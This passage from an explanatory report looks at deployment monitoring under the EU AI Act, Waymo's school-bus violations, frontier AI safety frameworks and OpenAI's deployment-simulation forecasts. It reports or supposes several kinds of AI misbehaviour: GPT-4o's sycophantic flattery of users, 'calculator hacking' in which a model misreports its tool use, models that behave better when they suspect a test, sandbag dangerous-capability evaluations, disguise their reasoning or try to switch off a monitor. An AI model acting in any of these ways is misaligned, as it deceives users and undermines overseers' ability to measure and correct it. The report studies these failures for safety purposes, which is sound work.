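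Incidents that cause no serious harm fall outside Article 73. If a recruitment program starts to rank good candidates slightly lower, people may not notice a serious incident, so the provider depends on its own monitoring under Article 72 to find the problem. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own rules on injuries.

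### Which duties apply now

The dates changed in July 2026, when the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement of the main rules on high-risk systems to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| Duty or system | Date in the amended Act |
|---|---|
| Article 9, for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
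| Article 9, for AI in the regulated products of Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 72 and 73 | 2 August 2026, the Act's general date |
| High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities and already on the market | Full compliance by 2 August 2030 |

It is unclear when Articles 72 and 73 begin to apply. The Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III, but these two articles are in Chapter IX. On that basis, Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*, an entry in a policy tracker, lists them as applicable since 2 August 2026. But the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that "the obligations regarding high-risk systems" begin in December 2027 and August 2028, and makes no exception for monitoring or incident reports.

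The two articles probably have little practical force yet, because the section that defines which systems are high-risk has been postponed, and so have the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. Under the Act's transitional rule, a high-risk system that was on the market before the main rules start is subject to the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date, with exceptions for the prohibitions and the rule for public authorities. This rule covers every high-risk system on sale in 2026. A provider could therefore argue that it owes neither monitoring nor reports until late 2027 at the earliest. But the legislators could have postponed Chapter IX and chose not to, so a cautious provider would start monitoring now.

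The Omnibus also softened Article 72, which originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the main duties begin for providers of Annex III systems. It has also issued draft guidance on incident reports, with definitions and practical examples (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*).

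The transitional rule creates the same problem as approval of a fixed design. It depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the market, so a company that sells one unit of its recruitment program in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies after December without meeting the high-risk requirements. If it later makes a significant change to the program to correct a bias, it has to meet all of them, including a conformity assessment (the formal check that a system meets the Act). A company with a flawed product would therefore have a financial reason to leave the design alone. The EU had a reasonable case for sparing makers of older products the cost of new rules, but it could have exempted changes whose only purpose is to reduce a known risk.

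### When an update needs a new assessment

Once the main rules apply, a provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this as a change that may affect the system's compliance, or a change in its intended purpose. *Article 43* exempts changes to a system that continues to learn, if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

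This resembles the FDA's change plan, but the exemption is worded for systems that adapt automatically in use. The brain-scan program does not, because the company retrains it and then releases a new version. However, the Act's definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that were not foreseen or planned in the first assessment. A company that described the retraining in its original documents should therefore avoid a new assessment even if the exemption does not apply.

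For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Reassessing a recruitment program is therefore cheaper and quicker than a new application to the FDA, but it provides less protection because the assessors work for the company that wants to release the update. Biometric systems and regulated products such as medical devices can require an outside assessor.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels research centre whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft, uses invented cases to show how hard it is to decide which changes count as substantial. In one, a retailer buys a program that ranks job applicants and lowers the cut-off for its shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provides. This may change the risk to applicants, even though the code and training data stay the same. In another version, the vendor replaces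 the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, and the accuracy of the rankings changes considerably. Whether either change is substantial depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated, so CERRE notes that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to write it.

Its hospital case is more worrying. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses A's estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm, with a looser threshold for low-risk patients to reduce alarm fatigue. The provider of A recalibrates its model on newer patient data, and A becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The update needs no new assessment because it follows a plan that the provider declared in advance. But C was validated on A's old scores, so its performance may fall even though C itself has not changed.

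Suppose, for example, that C catches 95% of deteriorating patients with the tight threshold and 80% with the loose one. If A's update moves 100 patients who will deteriorate from the high-risk group to the low-risk group, C would miss 20 of them instead of five, yet each provider could test its own product thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

Article 72 requires monitoring of interactions between AI systems "where relevant", which would cover this case. But A's provider may not know that C exists, and C's provider may not know that A has changed. Only the hospital is certain to know about both. It would make sense for A's provider to announce the update beforehand and for the hospital to test the two systems together, but someone has to be made responsible for these steps.

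### Rules for automated vehicles

Rules for self-driving cars put more emphasis on what happens on the road, because no test before approval can cover every situation a car will meet. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to report on the vehicles' safety in service. A draft UN regulation on automated driving systems would extend this approach to many more countries. It combines a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with monitoring and reporting in service. The UN's working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which adopts such rules, for a vote that June.

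In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a company can change its driving software without prior approval. The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate defects and require recalls. A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, but not illegal manoeuvres that don't result in a crash.

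### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how deployment feedback works when a company can change its product without first getting approval. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025 a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around the front of it. News media showed a video of the incident, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

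Most of the evidence came from Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras that film passing cars. On 20 November the school district wrote to Waymo that it had recorded 19 violations since the school year began in August. In one, a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo had told the district that it had updated its software to deal with the problem, but the district counted five violations in November after the update. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo declined.

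On 5 December Waymo announced that it would file a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall was a formal notice of a defect and its remedy. Waymo had already installed the corrected software on the affected cars by 17 November, so the recall changed nothing in the fleet, but it put the defect on the public record and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to hold the company to.

The violations continued after the remedy, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation. According to its preliminary account of an incident on 12 January, the car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote Waymo worker to confirm whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. An update to how the car recognises buses would not have prevented this, because the mistake was made by the remote worker, a human control meant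 to help the software. The hazard log therefore needed to list at least two causes for "car passes a stopped school bus".

| Feedback step | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Observation | The school district, with cameras on its buses, and a bystander's video in Atlanta |
| Reporting | The district, to Waymo, and the news media |
| Tracing to a cause | Waymo for the software, and later the NTSB for the remote worker |
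| Revised risk estimate | None made public |
| Decision on the design | Waymo, with NHTSA's investigation adding pressure |
| Check that the change worked | The district, whose cameras kept recording violations |

The district knew how many violations its cameras had caught, but only Waymo could supply the missing estimate of how often its cars met stopped buses. Without both numbers, nobody can compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. Waymo defended its record by citing its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians. That rate helps show whether its cars are safe overall, but it is a poor measure of this hazard, since a car could illegally pass many buses before a child was in its way.

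The district also supplied the check on whether an update had worked, although it had no duty to do so. Nineteen violations in about 13 weeks is roughly one and a half a week. At that rate, two weeks without a violation would happen by chance about 5% of the time, and three weeks about 1%. Waymo and the district could therefore have learned within a month whether an update had worked, if the cars met as many buses as before. Few products have such a good outside check. Without cameras on the buses, the first clear sign of the problem might have been an injured child.

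NHTSA can compel a company to answer its questions, which a school district cannot do. The threat of a forced recall probably also made a voluntary one more attractive. NHTSA contributed later than the district, and it did not find most of the incidents or design the repair.

### Fast updates or renewed review

The case for fast updates is strongest when a known fault is hurting people and the company can quickly reverse a bad change. Suppose a fault causes two serious injuries a month, and the company has an update that would prevent 90% of them but would take three months to review. Six serious injuries would be expected during the review, compared with 0.6 over the same period if the company released the update immediately and it worked as intended.

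But suppose the update might introduce a new fault that causes ten injuries a month. If the company would notice this after one month and restore the old version, a bad update leads to about 14 injuries over the three months. Releasing at once then causes fewer injuries on average unless the chance of a bad update exceeds 40%. If the company would not notice for the full three months, a bad update leads to about 31 injuries, and the limit falls to 18%. These figures assume that the review would catch every bad update, which favors waiting for the review. A company with good monitoring can therefore justify faster changes than one without it, so a regulator could reasonably make permission for fast updates depend on the quality of a company's monitoring.

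The argument for reviewing a product again after it changes is that monitoring would find some faults late or never. If an update makes a brain-scan program miss a rare kind of bleed, months may pass before anyone connects the deaths to the program. An outside reviewer can ask for a test on that kind of bleed before the update is released. Companies under pressure are also poor judges of their own repairs. Waymo, for example, wrongly believed that its first change had fixed its problem with school buses.

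Review can miss problems because a reviewer usually sees the same sort of evidence as the company, namely tests before release, and those tests can be based on the company's mistaken assumptions. A review of Waymo's software in November could have found the failure that occurred in January only if it had also examined the remote workers. Review also costs money whether or not it finds anything, and a company that expects a long wait may save its safety improvements for one large update, which is harder to test than several small ones.

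A change plan is a reasonable compromise for changes it can describe, because the reviewer examines the tests once and the company can then act quickly. For unforeseen hazards, regulators could offer a short review limited to the repair and its likely side effects, and require the company to report field results for a fixed period afterwards. The company should also keep the old version ready, though going back to it restores the old fault, as Baxter's customers found.

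Often the company can reduce the risk while the update is still being debated. Hospitals can send scans from the new scanners straight to a radiologist. Waymo could have kept its cars off the road for a few hours on school days, as the district asked. That would have worked whether the fault lay in the software or with the remote staff.

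## What frontier AI developers do with deployment evidence

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them, have no long-established product standard like ISO 14971 to follow and mostly write their own rules. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set out how each company finds, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Twelve of them had done so and six others had not by the time SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, compared the frameworks.

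### What the companies have promised

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means that a company does not mention the practice, 10% that it barely does, and 50% that it describes a structured approach with important gaps. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%.

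These criteria bear most directly on deployment feedback:

| Commitment | Companies scoring 10% or less | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A process for finding new risks after deployment | 9 of 12 | Meta and Cohere, 50% |
| Carrying new risks into the company's risk models | 10 of 12 | Meta, 75% |
| Checking that safeguards still work | 6 of 12 | Anthropic and OpenAI, 43% |
| Tracking outside changes, such as more skilled attackers | 10 of 12 | Google DeepMind, 50% |
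| Looking for unknown kinds of risk before release | 12 of 12 | 10% |

Meta did best because it described workshops in which experts look for new catastrophic outcomes, and promised to design new tests for any they find. Newly discovered hazards would then be covered in at least the next round of testing. However, Stelling and colleagues point out that the process started only if a model could carry out a whole threat scenario. A model that helped an attacker with four of five steps would not have started it. Cohere's process deals mostly with security weaknesses.

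The study scores published commitments rather than practice, so its scores may understate or overstate what a company does. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its tests, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The scores also show whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies it scored. G42 came third overall and does not lead on any row of the table.

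An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework listed the field evidence that its monitoring should draw on, including attempts at misuse and the results of continued testing. It also promised that the company "will" update its safety case. The next version refers only to "post-market monitoring" and says that the safety case "may" change if the company thinks it necessary. Google DeepMind's engineers may still be doing what they did before, but if they stopped, outsiders could no longer show that and hold the company to its word.

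At least three of the twelve companies have revised or added to their frameworks since SaferAI scored them. Anthropic completely rewrote its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in February 2026. It now publishes reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models, and in May it refined its rules for updating a single model's assessment between those reports. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July.

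Meta announced its revised framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework keeps the workshops and lowers the threshold for an extra one, which is now met if a model is likely to "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Meta also promises to include evidence from earlier, limited deployments in the safety report for each release, and to update that report promptly after a major incident. Both promises improve the written framework, but the second covers only the report. Updating the report doesn't change anything for users unless the model or its safeguards are also revised.

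OpenAI has added a second framework to comply with new laws in Europe and California. How OpenAI handled a faulty update in 2025 is better evidence of its practice than either framework.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their impulses. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. Other tests covered skills such as mathematics and coding, along with personality and general usefulness. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users to compare it with the current one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, and an agreeable model does well on all three.

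None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave discourages it. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. In risk management terms, OpenAI knew of the hazard but had no indicator for it. The only evidence against release was the expert testers' unease, which OpenAI overrode.

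Users soon noticed the problem, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so even an uncommon reaction to flattery could have affected many people.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after it finished releasing the update, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage until it could restore the previous version.

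OpenAI also changed how it approves releases. It said that behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, could now block a release even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It was adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Its account gives no figures for how often the faulty version flattered people or how much less often the restored version did, so outsiders cannot check whether the later changes worked.

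The episode only partly supports premise 3, that observation in use is needed to show which assumptions are false. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before the release, as it effectively conceded by adding a test afterwards. It could learn only from use how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI wrote that it had not seen as much a year earlier. This change made flattery more dangerous, because a user who asks whether to leave a marriage has more to lose from an agreeable answer than one who asks for a poem. But OpenAI could have learned of the change from records of how people were using earlier versions, without releasing a flawed model to 500 million people.

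### Testing the next model on real conversations

OpenAI has since developed a way to use such records before a release, described by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. Another AI model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, and a separate automated audit looks for new kinds. The share of bad replies is used to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. OpenAI can later check the forecast by repeating the measurement on real conversations with the released model.

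This connects several steps of deployment feedback that the companies' frameworks mostly leave separate. Developers draw the test from past use, use it to make a new risk estimate before the release decision, and check that estimate against later use.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts of the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the software after the release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that a typical forecast across the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7.

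OpenAI normally reports results on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these older tests correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in seven, while the simulation did so in 12.

Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The simulation's prediction was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rate changed substantially for 11 kinds, and the simulation was closer for eight of those. Those cases matter most to a release decision, but nobody knows before the release which rates will change substantially.

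The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated system and the real one. Williams and colleagues estimate that, without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also report that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, which is encouraging, although it is only one discovery and was made in hindsight.

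Real conversations have the further advantage of being hard for a model to recognise as a test. When asked to sort conversations into tests and ordinary use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It correctly labelled between 99% and 100% of conventional tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, conventional tests may make it look safer than it is.

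Agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, are harder to simulate because each step depends on files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. Once that model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool responses, its imitation was good enough that a model asked to pick out the real version was right only about half the time.

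Outsiders such as independent auditors could use a less accurate form of the method to get a rough picture of a model's behaviour without the company's private logs. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

Replaying old conversations might have exposed the flattery in GPT-4o, but only if the audit had detected it or someone had told the grader to look for it. The method is also poor at finding rare failures. OpenAI says it cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Yet if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, it would happen about 50 times a week. OpenAI therefore presents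 the method as a supplement to adversarial testing, in which experts try to provoke the worst behaviour they can.

### What the EU and California require

Two laws now require some of this. The EU's AI Act has provisions for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in addition to its rules for high-risk systems. A developer can show compliance with these provisions by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for both laws.

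OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with the Code. For each covered model, OpenAI keeps a report that justifies accepting the model's risks. It must revisit the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe the justification no longer holds, for example because further training has made the model more capable, people are using it in riskier ways, or a serious incident has occurred. Even without such grounds, it decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. OpenAI reviews the whole framework at least once a year.

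The six-month check is useful because it does not depend on anyone noticing a problem first. The exception for an upcoming release is riskier because a company that releases models frequently could invoke it often, leaving the old model without a fresh assessment while people are still using it.

Deployment evidence should also help developers find new risks. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, drafted a sample framework in the Code's vocabulary. The framework uses monitoring data and serious incident reports to identify risks. OpenAI lists similar sources for its risk assessments.

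Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and they face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to word them vaguely. For example, a company that says it "may" retest its safeguards every three months, rather than that it "will", can hardly violate its framework by skipping a test.

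OpenAI's incident plan covers much of the process between an incident and a design change. Staff investigate the root cause and scope, contain the problem, and then work on a longer-term solution. They may also write up the lessons "if needed". OpenAI states that it will not deploy a model with unacceptable residual risk unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce that risk. It makes no equally clear commitment to withdraw a model if the risk proves unacceptable after release.

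The flattery in GPT-4o would probably have fallen outside the most demanding of these duties. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. Its category of "harmful manipulation" covers organised campaigns to sway opinion or elections, not a chatbot telling lonely people what they want to hear. The strongest duties therefore apply to catastrophes, for which learning from events is least acceptable, while companies largely decide for themselves how to handle everyday misbehaviour, which they can observe and correct within days.

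### When the first event is too late

Aviation became safer partly through crash investigations. Stelling and colleagues argue that frontier AI developers may not get the same chance to learn from accidents. If a model helped someone release an engineered pathogen, or escaped human control, the harm could be global or irreversible, and no later version of the product would make up for it. Capabilities may also improve faster than safeguards. One of OpenAI's five criteria for choosing which risks to track is that the harm would be immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

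Even a long record without a catastrophe would be weak reassurance. Suppose a company wants at most a 1% chance that its model causes a catastrophe in the next billion conversations. The rate must then be no more than one in 100 billion conversations. Since *n* conversations without a catastrophe are still consistent with a rate of nearly 3/*n*, the company would need about 300 billion of them to show this from experience alone. That is 300 times as many conversations as it wants to make safe, and the company would be running the risk throughout.

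The argument correctly rules out waiting for the harm as a method, but premise 3 is about observing the assumptions behind an assessment, and many of these can fail visibly without a catastrophe. If a company assumes that its safeguards stop 99% of requests for help with a weapon, it can count the requests that get through without waiting for anyone to build one. How far premise 3 holds for a given catastrophe depends on whether smaller, visible failures would come first.

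Staged release is the simplest way to limit the damage from a new model's problems while looking for them. A company gives the model to a few users, watches what happens and then widens access. Under its revised framework, Meta carries out a preliminary assessment before it gives a markedly more capable model to a limited percentage of users. Staged release works for harms that grow with the number of users and show up quickly, such as bad advice or faulty code. Even then, the company has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's A/B test of its sycophantic update was a staged release, and the results favored the update.

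Staging does much less to prevent harms that a single user can cause. A developer can keep most attackers out by restricting early access to vetted users, but it then learns little about what attackers will do later. Staging outside the company also comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes during internal use, and the developer cannot reverse a release once it has published the model's weights.

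Near misses, events that could have caused the harm but did not, let developers learn about a risk without a catastrophe. For example, a developer might block a user who is clearly trying to make a toxin, or catch an agent trying to switch off its monitor. These events can reveal new methods of attack and weak safeguards, so they are most useful against misuse and loss of control on systems that the developer runs and monitors itself. They help little with copies of a model running on other people's computers. Other developers can learn from a near miss only if the developer that observed it shares it, and participants in NIST's workshops said that companies have little incentive to report incidents.

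Precursor events, like the alarm failures at the overfilling tank, are more common still. If a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and a second check misses 10% of those, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past both. The company can measure each rate without anyone being hurt. This method suits catastrophes with a known path and several barriers along it. xAI, for instance, has published five steps by which AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. As with the tank's shut-off valve, the method is least informative about the last barrier, such as the practical difficulty of producing a weapon.

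Counting precursors is not very useful without a limit to compare the count with. Stelling and colleagues found that no company set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to bypass them. Meta has since published some. As an illustration, it would require safe answers to at least 80% of the questions in one test on biological weapons, and 40% when testers use a typical range of attacks. The second figure is strikingly low, but outsiders can at least criticise it and Meta can raise it.

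The remaining reply is stronger assessment in advance, so that a company can act before any harm occurs. It can test a model for dangerous abilities, set limits with a margin for error, and prepare safeguards before the model reaches those limits. OpenAI says that it has treated models as having crossed a limit when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This is the right approach to irreversible harms because the company needs evidence of safety before it proceeds.

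Assessment in advance covers irreversible misuse better than the other replies do, provided someone has already thought of the danger and can test for it. It is weakest against unknown hazards, which none of the twelve frameworks had a proper process for finding. Deployment evidence can help find them because real conversations show what people are trying to do with a model and which safeguards they have learned to bypass. A company can use both to design tests for its next model, but this comes too late if the current model has already caused the catastrophe.

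A model that conceals its abilities or intentions is the hardest case, because it could deliberately perform badly in a test of dangerous skills and behave well while it is being watched. A staged release might then go smoothly, and recorded near misses would include only the attempts that monitoring caught. Williams and colleagues add that graders often detect deception by reading the model's written reasoning, which future models may learn to disguise. Companies' planned safeguards against loss of control were also the weakest part of their promises to reduce risk, with a median score of 6%.

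If none of these methods gives enough confidence, the company can still withhold the model. No company scored above 50% for a commitment to stop development or deployment when its safeguards prove insufficient. Anthropic, one of the four that reached 50%, removed its promise to pause unilaterally when it rewrote its policy in 2026. It says it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, so the decision rests with a company that would lose money by pausing.
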